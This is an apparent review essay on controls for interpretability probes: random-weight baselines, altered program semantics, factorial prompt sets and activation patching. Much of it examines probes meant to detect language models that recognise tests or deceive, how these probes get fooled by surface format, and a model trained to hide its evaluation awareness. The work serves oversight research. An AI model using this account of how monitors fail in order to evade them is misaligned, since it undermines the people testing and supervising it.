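In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to describe any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to contain none. It collects examples from probing, sparse autoencoders, feature attribution and causal methods, all of which can produce plausible results on networks with random weights.

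A network with random weights gives the word "awful" a meaningless vector, but it gives the same one every time. So a probe trained on the average of a review's word vectors can learn which words tend to occur in bad reviews, much as a word-count classifier would.

The paper proposes a test. The researcher fits the same kind of probe to $B$ copies of the network with different random weights and counts how many score at least as well as the probe on the trained network. The p-value is

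$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that do at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01.

The experiments used 100 random copies. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. For the coordinates of places, the researchers kept the word embeddings of a small model, Pythia-160m, and randomised everything after them. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and by the end of the network they were clearly better than the random copies.

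Randomising the whole model measures what training contributed in total, whereas keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest measures what the later layers contributed. A trained embedding for "Lima" may already contain information about Peru, which only the first method counts as a contribution of training.

A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed a network that builds molecules step by step. Linear probes could predict properties such as size and drug-likeness from its activations, and shuffled-label controls scored at chance, as they should. But probes on an untrained network with the same architecture did almost as well on every property. For drug-likeness, $R^2$ was 0.581 for the untrained network and 0.586 for the trained one. These properties are all functions of the graph of the molecule's atoms, which the network receives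 as input.

The trained network produces high-scoring molecules and the untrained one can't, so the tie means that the probes were insensitive to what the trained network had learned. A S and colleagues used only one random initialisation, which matters little with differences this small but would have mattered more if the trained network had led by a few points.

Language models usually gain more from training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for interpretable features in three language models and in copies with random weights. The trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84 and the random ones between 0.60 and 0.68. The paper attributes the random models' success to similarities between input embeddings, which the random layers preserve.

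Untrained networks and control tasks can also lead to different conclusions about the same representation. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network that ran on ELMo's word vectors, and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so training the layers seemed to add almost nothing. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the untrained network relies more on the word's identity to reach similar accuracy.

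### Why a surface probe can pass both controls

A probe that reads only surface features can be highly selective, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they describe high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

Probe A from the made-up dataset of test prompts detects the layout of a benchmark question and is right 95% of the time. For a control task, a researcher might give each topic a random label, so that all chemistry prompts count as tests and all cooking prompts as ordinary use. If layout and topic are unrelated, a probe that can read only the layout scores about 50% on these labels. Probe A's selectivity is therefore about 45 points, even though changing the concept while keeping the layout fixed never changes its output.

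Probe A can also pass the untrained-network control. Suppose the layout appears in a few tokens near the start of the prompt, and the probe reads the last position. A trained network may carry the layout information forward because it helps predict the next word. A random network mixes the tokens indiscriminately, and a probe on it might score 70%, 25 points below Probe A. Training would have added those 25 points by making a surface feature easier to read.

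Both controls are worth running. A control task shows how much a probe could have memorised, and an untrained network shows how much of the probe's accuracy could come from the architecture and the input alone. Neither compares the trained model's activations with the surface features of the text, so neither can replace a text-only baseline or prompts that vary the concept and the surface features separately.

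### Changing the meaning of the words

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) found a control that addresses what a probe could work out from the text. They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on half a million short programs for Karel, a robot that moves around an eight-by-eight grid. The language has five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Before each program, the training text included five starting grids and the grid the program should produce from each, but never the states in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

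Jin and Rinard then trained probes to read the robot's current state from the model's activations as it wrote each command. The state was the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for a probe with two hidden layers.

These scores don't show that the model was tracking the robot. The model's activations might contain only the starting grid and a list of the commands so far, and the probe might have learned to execute those commands. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. Random labels can't test it. Executing the commands wouldn't produce those labels, so a probe that had learned to execute them would fail, just as a probe that read the robot's state directly would.

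To address this, they changed what the commands mean. In one version, "turn left" means turn right and vice versa. In a more drastic version, every command gets a new meaning. They executed the same programs under the new meanings, recorded the new states and trained new probes to predict them from the original activations. If the activations hold only a list of commands, probes should learn both sets of meanings equally well. If they hold the robot's real state, the original meanings should be easier to learn.

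| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The original meanings were easier for every probe to decode than the swapped ones. The gap was smaller for the most powerful probe, probably because it could learn to convert the real state into the swapped one.

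A phase early in training provided a useful check on the method. The model wrote the same program for every problem, nine commands to pick up a marker. Probes seemed accurate because they had so few different programs to learn, but the gap in accuracy between the original and swapped meanings was close to zero, as it should be for a model that doesn't yet understand the language.

### Three paths from the rules to the probe's accuracy

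Jin and Rinard turned this idea into a general method in *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), using mediation analysis. The treatment is the set of rules $M$ that generates the data, such as what each command does to the robot. These rules can affect the probe's accuracy along three paths:

1. They shape the model's training text, and through it the model's weights.
2. They shape the text that the researcher later gives the model to collect activations.
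3. They determine the labels that train and score the probe.

Only the first path involves anything the model learned, so the trained model is the mediator. Of the five estimands, this is closest to the training effect, except that the control model has learned different rules instead of having random weights.

Let $A(r, s)$ be the accuracy of a probe when the model has trained under rules $r$ and the probing data follow rules $s$. If $M'$ is an alternative set of rules, the natural indirect effect through the trained model is

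$$NIE = A(M, M) - A(M', M)$$

The version of the indirect effect defined as $TE - NDE$ corresponds to the accuracy the probe would lose if the model had trained in a world with different rules while the probe's task stayed the same.

Measuring it directly requires training a second language model under $M'$. It is much cheaper to keep the model and change the probe's task, which gives a different quantity:

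$$D = A(M, M) - A(M, M')$$

A positive $D$ implies a positive indirect effect if the alternative rules are a fair comparison. To say what that means, let $a(s)$ be the accuracy a probe would reach under rules $s$ from a bare record of the text, with no help from anything the model learned. Two conditions are enough:

1. The alternative task is at least as easy to learn from the record: $a(M') \ge a(M)$.
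2. Training under $M'$ helps with $M$ no more than training under $M$ helps with $M'$: $A(M', M) - a(M) \le A(M, M') - a(M')$.

The proof takes two steps. Rearranging the second condition and then applying the first gives

$$A(M', M) \le A(M, M') + a(M) - a(M') \le A(M, M')$$

Subtracting both ends from $A(M, M)$ gives $NIE \ge D$, so $D$ is a lower bound on the indirect effect. If $D$ is positive, the indirect effect is too.

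The first condition rules out positive results that arise only because the alternative is harder. The drastic version of the Karel experiment may have this problem. The new meanings increase the number of commands that turn the robot from two of five to four of five, so a probe has to track more turns to determine which way the robot faces. This could account for some of the drop from 63.2% to 53.1%.

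Swapping left and right is a much better comparison, because renaming two commands converts either set of rules into the other. The symmetry isn't perfect, though, because the prompt includes the final grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original rules. Near the end of a program, a probe could guess the robot's current state from a copy of the final grid, and this would help much less with the swapped meanings. Testing the probes only on the early steps of long programs would show whether this matters.

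### When accuracy and the difference disagree

In the Karel results, raw accuracy and $D$ can point in opposite directions. Jin and Rinard also trained probes to read the robot's state from earlier in the program and to predict it one or two commands ahead. These are some of the scores for probes with one hidden layer:

| State | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
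| Two commands earlier | 82.8 | 81.2 | 1.6 |
| One command ahead | 75.1 | 72.2 | 2.9 |
| Two commands ahead | 72.5 | 69.1 | 3.4 |

Higher raw accuracy on the robot's past states than on its future ones doesn't show that the model represents the past better. A record of the commands is enough to work out an earlier state, so a probe can learn either set of meanings almost equally well. The model hasn't yet written the commands that determine a future state, so a probe probably has to rely more on what the model has worked out. The growing difference fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because $D$ is only a lower bound on the indirect effect and the final grids in the prompt may help more with later states.

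Latent causal probing interprets a positive effect under at least one choice of probe settings as evidence that the model has learned something about the rules. This definition is reasonable because a powerful probe can learn both tasks and hide a real effect, as the small gaps for the two-layer Karel probe suggest. But a researcher who tries many settings will sometimes find a positive effect by chance, so the significance test has to account for the number of settings tried.

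### Why natural text is harder

In a synthetic language, a researcher can change one rule and recompute everything that follows from it. *Latent Causal Probing* acknowledges that this is difficult outside synthetic languages, because the researcher has to know what the text would have been under different rules. Some properties may have no sensible alternative. The paper's example is part of speech, since it is unclear what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

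For factual truth, the problem is that the alternative task is harder, so the first condition may not hold. A researcher could invent a world in which countries have exchanged capitals, so that "Lima is the capital of Chile" is true, and train a new probe on those labels. Capitals don't follow a rule that a probe could learn from some countries and apply to others, so the probe would fail on new countries whatever the model represented.

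Deception is harder still, because nobody can write down the rules that determine when a speaker deceives, let alone change one and regenerate a model's training text. Researchers can usually change only the prompt.

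## Varying the concept and the surface of the prompt separately

In most datasets, the concept and the surface of the prompt change together. For example, test questions look like tests and ordinary requests don't, so a probe's score can't show whether the probe responds to the concept or the surface. The usual remedy in experimental design is a factorial set, which contains every combination of the two, including tests that look like ordinary requests and ordinary requests that look like tests.

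### Four cells and three differences

With the concept $C$ and a surface feature $F$ each 0 or 1, there are four groups of prompts, or cells. If $p_{cf}$ is the probe's average output in the cell where $C=c$ and $F=f$, the concept effect is $p_{1f} - p_{0f}$ and the surface effect is $p_{c1} - p_{c0}$. The design also gives their interaction:

$$\text{interaction} = (p_{11} - p_{01}) - (p_{10} - p_{00})$$

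The interaction is how much the concept effect changes when the surface changes. All three are worth calculating from the probe's raw scores as well as its yes-or-no predictions, because when two cells fall on the same side of the threshold, the predictions show no effect even if the scores separate the cells perfectly.

The same fitted probe has to score every cell, because refitting can itself change the score. *The Truth Was Never Gone* instructed Llama-3.1-8B to tell an ally the truth and deceive a rival, using 15 wordings of the system prompt, and fitted truth probes on the ally conversations. With a probe refitted for each wording, AUROC on the rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted on one wording and tested on the other 14, scored between 0.875 and 1.000, so most of the apparent effect of the wording came from refitting.

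The cleanest way to fill the cells is with minimal pairs, prompts that differ in a single word or token. Any difference in the activations must then come from that word, but the activations can encode the word itself as well as the concept. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, made ten copies of each of a set of arithmetic word problems, changing only the last digit of one number. With the average over the ten copies subtracted, a probe at the last token of the prompt could usually read the digit in all four models tested. In one of them, Ouro-1.4B, it could also read a colour word from an irrelevant sentence with at least 99% accuracy. So a probe trained on "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator" may have learned only to detect "evaluator". The test prompts should express the concept in words that the training pairs didn't use.

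For longer texts, a person or a language model usually has to rewrite the prompt, changing the format while trying to keep the content. Another option is to write each family of prompts from scratch. *Structured but Silent*, a study of what a user's request requires, labeled requests by whether they need outside information, whether they need any processing, and whether they change something in the world. It used 210 families of eight requests, written so that the requests in a family share a scenario and cover all eight combinations of these yes-or-no properties. Because every scenario appears with every label, the scenario alone can't predict the label.

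### The format effect in evaluation-awareness probes

Devbunova built a factorial set to test probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Researchers had typically trained such probes to separate benchmark questions from chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova's four cells came from these sources:

| | Evaluation | Deployment (ordinary use) |
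|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines of MuTual dialogues | Opening messages from ShareGPT |

MMLU is a benchmark of general knowledge, ARC of school science, GSM8K of arithmetic, and MuTual of reasoning about dialogues. ShareGPT is a collection of people's conversations with chatbots.

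A probe could have used length to tell benchmark questions from ShareGPT messages, since the median question had 248 characters and the median message 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages from each bin, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind with nearly the same distribution of lengths.

Another problem was that DeepSeek-V3, which produced the rewrites, sometimes filled in the answer. The probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation with those answers left in, and 94% to 95% after Devbunova removed them. The leaked answers had hidden part of the probe's reliance on format, whereas leaks usually make a probe look better than it is.

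The standard probe was trained only on the original benchmark questions and the casual ShareGPT messages. A second probe was trained on all four cells, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation, using layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column is the concept effect, in percentage points.

| Probe and format | Evaluation | Deployment | Effect of context |
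|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, benchmark format | 98.8 | 94.5 | 4.3 |
| Standard, casual format | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Retrained, benchmark format | 98.5 | 7.2 | 91.3 |
| Retrained, casual format | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100 |

Changing the format changes the standard probe's result by 94.5 points among deployment prompts and 98.8 points among evaluation prompts, while changing the context hardly affects it.

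The effect of 94.5 is the most trustworthy of these effects because it is the only one that comes from changing prompts. The others compare prompts from different datasets. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote only the messages that suited a benchmark format, but this selection can't explain the result, because the probe classified none of the casual ShareGPT messages as evaluation. Rewriting alone can't explain it either, because the probe still classified about 0% of the messages as evaluation when DeepSeek-V3 put them into a formal academic tone without a benchmark format.

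### Whether retraining recovered the concept

Devbunova concludes that the retrained probe learned the underlying concept, but the probe could also have achieved the effects of 91.3 and 100 points by recognising where the prompts came from. Every evaluation prompt came from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or MuTual, and every deployment prompt came from ShareGPT. Devbunova pooled the cells and used 80% of the prompts for training and 20% for testing, so the test contained no new sources.

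The MuTual cell makes this explanation quite likely. Devbunova used only the first line of each dialogue and describes the result as an approximation. An opening line without a question about it gives a model little reason to think it is being tested, yet the retrained probe classified all of these lines as evaluation. The probe may have learned to tell scripted dialogue from requests to a chatbot. It may also have used length, because the MuTual lines are shorter and the length matching didn't cover them. The table counts the standard probe's 0% on this cell as a failure, but that could even be the right answer.

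Neither probe classified any of the 920 harmful requests from HarmBench and a similar benchmark, AdvBench, as evaluation. A probe that had learned a general concept of evaluation might have flagged some of them. This is weaker evidence, though, because Llama may not represent those requests as tests either.

A researcher could train the probe without MuTual and GSM8K, then test it on those datasets and on deployment prompts from a source other than ShareGPT. Each ShareGPT message and its rewrite should both be in the training set or both in the test set. If the effect of context remained large, source recognition would no longer be a good explanation for it.

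Whatever that test found, the standard probe's failure is weak evidence about what Llama represents. The probe failed because its training data did not separate context from format. A probe trained on data that does might find the concept in the same activations.

In one example, *The Truth Was Never Gone* trained Gemma-2-9B to play the ally-and-rival game by rewarding truthful answers to allies and false ones to rivals. A truth probe fitted only on the ally conversations, where the true answer is always the prescribed one, had an average AUROC of 0.006 on the rival conversations. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be decoded from them. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the two scores don't isolate the effect of separating the labels. The prompt also states the truth, and the probe may be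 reading a copy of it.

Even if retraining had failed, the information could still have been present. In Shalev Merin's experiments, an ordinary probe given one prompt at a time never read the copied digit with more than 52% accuracy, even after about 45,000 training questions. The minimal-pair method read it with 79% to 96% accuracy on the same test questions.

### Matched pairs and rewrites in later studies

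Later studies have found that a probe direction depends heavily on the wording of the matched pair used to build it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* combined each of six ways of announcing an evaluation with each of six ways of suggesting ordinary use, keeping the task text the same. It built a probe direction from each of the 36 combinations and checked whether the direction's score rose or fell with model size across four Qwen2.5 models. The correlation with size was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15, ranging from −0.99 to 0.94. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for different wordings.

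Each wording of "you are being evaluated" is therefore a different treatment, and a study that uses only one can't separate the effect of the concept from the effect of that wording. The paper estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs about nine wordings if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

Deception probes are similarly sensitive. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in probe performance, while the training data explained only 2.5%. The paper infers that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of the lie. But a probe that had learned the wording of the system prompt would produce the same pattern. Distinguishing the two explanations would require several wordings of the system prompt for each kind of intent.

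Matched training pairs also don't help if the test set is still confounded. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probe directions from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they announced a real user or an evaluator. In all six models, the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, although some layers were below chance. But the test compared messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and these differ in much more than whether someone is testing the model.

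*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that the signal persists when prompts are rewritten. The researchers trained a probe on a standard set of prompts labelled as testing or deployment, and its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above on every rewritten version. But when one model was asked whether it was being tested, its accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. They concluded that the rewrites disrupted the model's answers but left the representation intact.

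However, the rewrites are a weak test of the probe. At least three versions only added the same text to every prompt, such as a notice that the AI is being tested, so the original differences between the two classes remained. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* reports that word counts alone separate the classes in this dataset with an AUROC of 0.993.

Devbunova's crossed prompts are a harder test. On these, Nayan and colleagues used a different kind of probe, built from contrasting prompts in another dataset. Across ten Gemma models, its AUROC was 0.63 to 0.75 at the best layer and 0.46 to 0.60 averaged over layers. There may be some signal that doesn't depend on format, but these figures are far below 0.98.

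### What the prompt is and what the model takes it for

All of these comparisons label a prompt by where it came from, which is the right label for a probe meant to detect tests. But if a probe is meant to detect whether the model represents the prompt as a test, the format effect may not be an error.

Nayan and colleagues also asked models directly about the crossed prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova probed, was right about more than 90% of the evaluation prompts in benchmark format but almost none of the deployment prompts in that format. It evidently classified nearly all benchmark-format prompts as tests. Devbunova's standard probe did too, so it may have accurately reflected the model's own judgement on those prompts.

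Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to explain such judgements. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned the format or artificial-looking details. The share fell to about 60% in models of around 12 billion parameters, which more often mentioned known benchmarks or the likely purpose of the prompt. A model's stated reasons may not match its computation, but the pattern suggests that small models often base the belief on format.

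Testing a probe for that belief requires a label for the belief itself. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in words. The model used the symbol on 90.8% of MMLU questions, 7.7% of WildChat messages and none of the HarmBench prompts. Labels based on the source of each prompt would therefore have been wrong for every HarmBench prompt. The symbol seems to follow the belief, because stating in the system prompt that this was an evaluation raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 94.3%.

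Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from the activations with ten linear probes, four of them built from contrasting prompts, but none did so reliably. They had built the probes on the original Qwen model so that the probes could not learn the symbol, and the extra training may have moved the relevant directions. Even so, researchers have been using the same kinds of probes to measure evaluation awareness.

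### Prompts with misleading cues

A cheaper version of the factorial design uses only prompts whose surface suggests the wrong label. For a probe that gives yes-or-no verdicts, its accuracy on these prompts, together with its accuracy on prompts where the surface suggests the right label, determines both average effects:

$$\text{average concept effect} = \text{Acc}_{\text{agree}} + \text{Acc}_{\text{mislead}} - 1$$

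$$\text{average surface effect} = \text{Acc}_{\text{agree}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{mislead}}$$

A probe that reads only the surface scores 1 and 0, which gives a concept effect of 0 and a surface effect of 1. Both formulas weight the cells equally.

The misleading requests in *Structured but Silent* are a test of this kind. One of them says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests checking a live inventory, but the answer is in the request. To count as correct, a classifier had to get all three properties right:

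| | Main test | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence encoder | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probes' lead over the best text-only baseline grew from 7–9 points to 20–24, which is good evidence that they use something the baselines miss. But the probes also lost about a third of their accuracy, so the prompt's surface still influences them.

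The size of that influence varies by property. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe for whether a request needs processing was 97% accurate on the main test and 67% on misleading requests. If we treat the main test as the case where surface and concept agree, the concept effect is about 0.64 and the surface effect about 0.30. These figures are rough because the misleading requests may be harder in other ways. For whether a request changes something in the world, accuracy was 99% on the main test and 97% on misleading requests, so the surface effect almost disappears. However, this best result is on the property closest to being a surface feature, because the researchers assigned its label strictly by the verbs in the request, so "book a hotel" counts as a change and "find a hotel" doesn't.

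The same idea works for deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested two published deception probes on entirely honest text that kept surface features of deceptive text, so any alarm would be false. They warn that a deception probe may be responding to villainous characters, role-play or high-stakes vocabulary. This test can reveal that a probe responds to surface features, but a probe that never raised an alarm would also pass. The test set therefore also needs deceptive examples that look innocent.

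### When the surface cannot stay fixed

Some concepts can't change unless the text does. Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, ran into this when they used mediation analysis to separate the effects of a question's meaning and its form on a model's answers. They wanted the effect of the meaning with the form held fixed. But changing "50" in "What is 50 times 20?" changes both, and no question has the old number and the new wording at once. They settled for an approximation:

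$$P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{meaning and form edited}) - P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{form edited})$$

For multiplication, the first edit blanks out a number and the second blanks out a nearby word such as "is". The difference between their effects on the model's answer was positive for most of the 12 models tested, and zero for a model with random weights. One could calculate the same difference for a probe's output instead of the model's answer. The difference isolates the effect of meaning only if both edits disturb the form equally, and blanking out a number may disturb it more than blanking out "is".

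With factual statements, a researcher can at least balance the words. "Lima is the capital of Peru" and "Santiago is the capital of Chile" are true, and swapping the countries makes both false. Each word then appears equally often in true and false statements, so no single word predicts the label, although familiar pairs such as "Lima" and "Peru" still do.

For a value that the model calculates, such as $a+b$, Shalev Merin kept the numbers and changed the operation. If the activations only mix the two numbers together, the sum should be no more prominent in addition problems than in subtraction problems. Let $D_+$ be the share of variance explained by $a+b$ minus the share explained by $a-b$ in addition problems, and let $D_-$ be the reverse in subtraction problems. The test statistic is

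$$I = \frac{D_+ + D_-}{2}$$

If sums are easier to read by 0.06 in both kinds of problem, then $D_+ = 0.06$, $D_- = -0.06$ and $I = 0$. In the test on Ouro-1.4B, the sign of an unwritten intermediate result followed the operation, but this accounted for less than 1% of the remaining variance.

An empty cell is a more serious problem. Without the rewritten ShareGPT messages, Devbunova's standard probe would have had results only from the other three cells, 98.8%, 0% and 0%. A probe that detects format would produce these results, but so would one that detects only genuine tests in benchmark format. A researcher could estimate the missing result by assuming that the effects of context and format add up, but that assumption rules out the second possibility without testing it.

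Finally, a rewrite can change several things at once. Turning a message into a multiple-choice question adds a template and four invented answers, and it arguably turns the message into a quiz, so the context may have changed as well. Singh and Chaudhary had a language model remove wording associated with evaluation and add wording associated with ordinary use. This changed the models' verdicts on 48% of prompts on average, but it's unclear whether the removal or the addition was responsible. Making one change at a time would separate their effects. It also helps to have the same language model rewrite the prompts in every cell, including those that keep their original format, so that traces of its style don't predict the label.

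## Changing the activations to see what the probe reads and what the model uses

A researcher can change one component inside the network instead of rewriting the prompt. The probe's score then shows whether that component affects the probe. Measuring the model's answer as well shows whether the model uses what the probe reads.

### Activation patching step by step

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, explains activation patching with two prompts. The source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", leads to "Paris", and the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", leads to "Rome". The experiment takes three runs:

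1. Run the model on the source prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the target prompt and record the output.
3. Run the target prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and token position with the saved one.

If the output of the third run moves towards "Paris", the saved activation carried information that distinguishes the prompts. Researchers usually repeat this for many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

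According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying an activation into a run that lacks the behaviour tests whether the activation is sufficient to produce it, and disrupting an activation in a run that has the behaviour tests whether it is necessary. Suppose two attention heads both carry the landmark's name, and either one is enough for the model to answer "Paris". Copying one head's output into the Colosseum run produces "Paris", but replacing one head's output in the Eiffel Tower run doesn't change the answer, because the other head still carries the name.

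### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues used patching to compute natural direct and indirect effects. Their outcome $y$ was the probability of the pronoun that goes against a profession's stereotype, divided by the probability of the one that fits it. Let $x$ be the original prompt, $x'$ the prompt with a gendered word in place of the profession, and $Z$ the chosen components. For each prompt, the effects are

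$$TE = \frac{y(x')}{y(x)} - 1, \qquad NDE = \frac{y(x', Z(x))}{y(x)} - 1, \qquad NIE = \frac{y(x, Z(x'))}{y(x)} - 1$$

For the change from "nurse" to "man", the total effect was $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$. These effects were averaged over 2,873 prompts, made from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions.

In GPT-2 small, patching all the neurons at the profession's position had an average effect of 112.3. Patching 4% of the neurons was enough to match it, and more than half of these were in the word embeddings or the first layer. Much of the effect therefore passes through activations that are still close to the word itself.

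When Vig and colleagues patched the neurons one at a time, the separate effects summed to only 4.0. They describe the neurons as amplifying one another, but measuring the outcome as a ratio may explain some of the gap between this sum and the joint effect. If ten neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.6, their separate effects sum to 6 and their joint effect is $1.6^{10} - 1 \approx 109$. On a logarithmic scale, the separate effects would sum exactly to the joint effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends including a logarithmic outcome. Similarly, a probe's raw score is more informative than its predicted class.

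In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied the same formulas to subject–verb agreement. They found that GPT-2 uses two mechanisms, one active only when the subject and verb are adjacent.

The 112.3 is necessarily also the total effect, because the patch included the embedding of the profession and so turned the run on "nurse" into a run on "man". Patching every position at a later layer also transfers the whole effect. It moves the words, the format and anything the model has inferred together, so it can't show which of them a probe reads. Showing that requires a smaller mediator, such as a few attention heads.

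### The probe's score as the outcome

Mueller and colleagues note that the outcome of a patching experiment can be any number computed inside the network. If the outcome is a probe's score $s$ and the two inputs differ in the concept, the share of the difference that a patch transfers is

$$\text{share}(Z) = \frac{s(x, Z(x')) - s(x)}{s(x') - s(x)}$$

If the two inputs score −1.2 and 2.1 and patching three heads raises the lower score to 0.9, those heads transfer $2.1/3.3$, or 64%, of the difference. The shares of different components may not add up to 100%, because components can duplicate or amplify one another.

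Few studies have done this. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 conversations about planning research, as characters ranging from a high-school student to a professor. The characters never stated their credentials. A probe for the partner's level of expertise reached its highest accuracy, 79%, at layer 8 of 80. Chance was 25%, and a classifier using five surface features, such as sentence length and hedging words, reached 32%.

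Okamoto and Sarti then took pairs of conversations that differed in the partner's level of expertise. They added the difference in activations at one layer and measured the score of a probe at the last layer they sampled. The share of the difference that transferred was 0.01 from layer 8, 0.86 from layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40 onwards. They conclude that the model represents expertise early, but the representation has no causal role until about halfway through the network.

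The results have a less interesting explanation. The added difference comes from the final token position, and the patch probably changes only that position. If so, after a patch at layer 8, attention in later layers keeps bringing in information from the partner's unchanged messages. A patch at layer 40 already includes most of what attention would have brought in. The share would then rise with depth for almost anything the model gathers from earlier text.

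The outcome is also doubtful, because probes for the partner's level were near chance by layer 40, well before the layer where Okamoto and Sarti measured the score. With 56 speakers and 8,192 activations, a probe can separate the conversations it was fitted to without detecting expertise. Late patches replaced about a third of the five most likely next tokens but had almost no effect on what the model would write next. The KL divergence, which measures the overall change in the model's next-token probabilities, was around $10^{-8}$, meaning that only about 0.01% of the probability moved.

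Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced a probe's score back to sparse features, each of which is active on only a few inputs. For every prompt, they also traced the model's next token. They then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two traces, or in both. These are their results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
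|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Probe's trace only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Token's trace only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Both traces | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that the model uses separable mechanisms to represent a concept and to choose its output. This conclusion fits toxicity much better than truthfulness, where the features in both traces accounted for most of the score. They measured only the next token, so a feature that changes only a later part of the answer would count as having no effect. The experiment also does not establish whether the toxicity features respond to offensive words or to a hostile meaning.

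A linear probe that reads attention heads directly doesn't need patching for this kind of breakdown, because its score is already a sum. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained such probes to identify the relation between two named things, such as parent and child. The output of head $h$ at position $t$ is a weighted sum over earlier positions $j$:

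$$\Delta_h(t) = \sum_j W_h\,\text{Attn}_h(t,j)\,V_h(j)$$

Here $V_h(j)$ is the information available at position $j$, $\text{Attn}_h(t,j)$ is the attention paid to it, and $W_h$ converts the result into the head's contribution to the residual stream. Multiplying each term by the probe's weights gives that position's contribution to the score.

The probes chose correctly among five relations about 90% of the time, and few of their errors seemed to come from relying on suggestive words. But an analysis of errors would miss any cases where a shortcut produced the correct answer. Also, the activation at the position of "mother" may already include information from the rest of the sentence, so a contribution from that position might not come from the word itself.

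### Separating copied words from computed content

There seems to be no published experiment that separates these two for a probe's score, though the design is simple. Suppose a truth probe gives "Lima is the capital of Peru" a high score, and some attention heads at the last token affect it. The heads might bring in the name of the city, which later layers compare with the country, or they might bring in a verdict that the model has already reached. Patching those heads from three other sentences would distinguish the two:

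| Source of the patch | If the heads carry the city | If the heads carry the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Santiago is the capital of Peru" (false) | Score falls | Score falls |
| "Santiago is the capital of Chile" (true) | Score falls | No change |
| "Lima is the capital of Chile" (false) | No change | Score falls |

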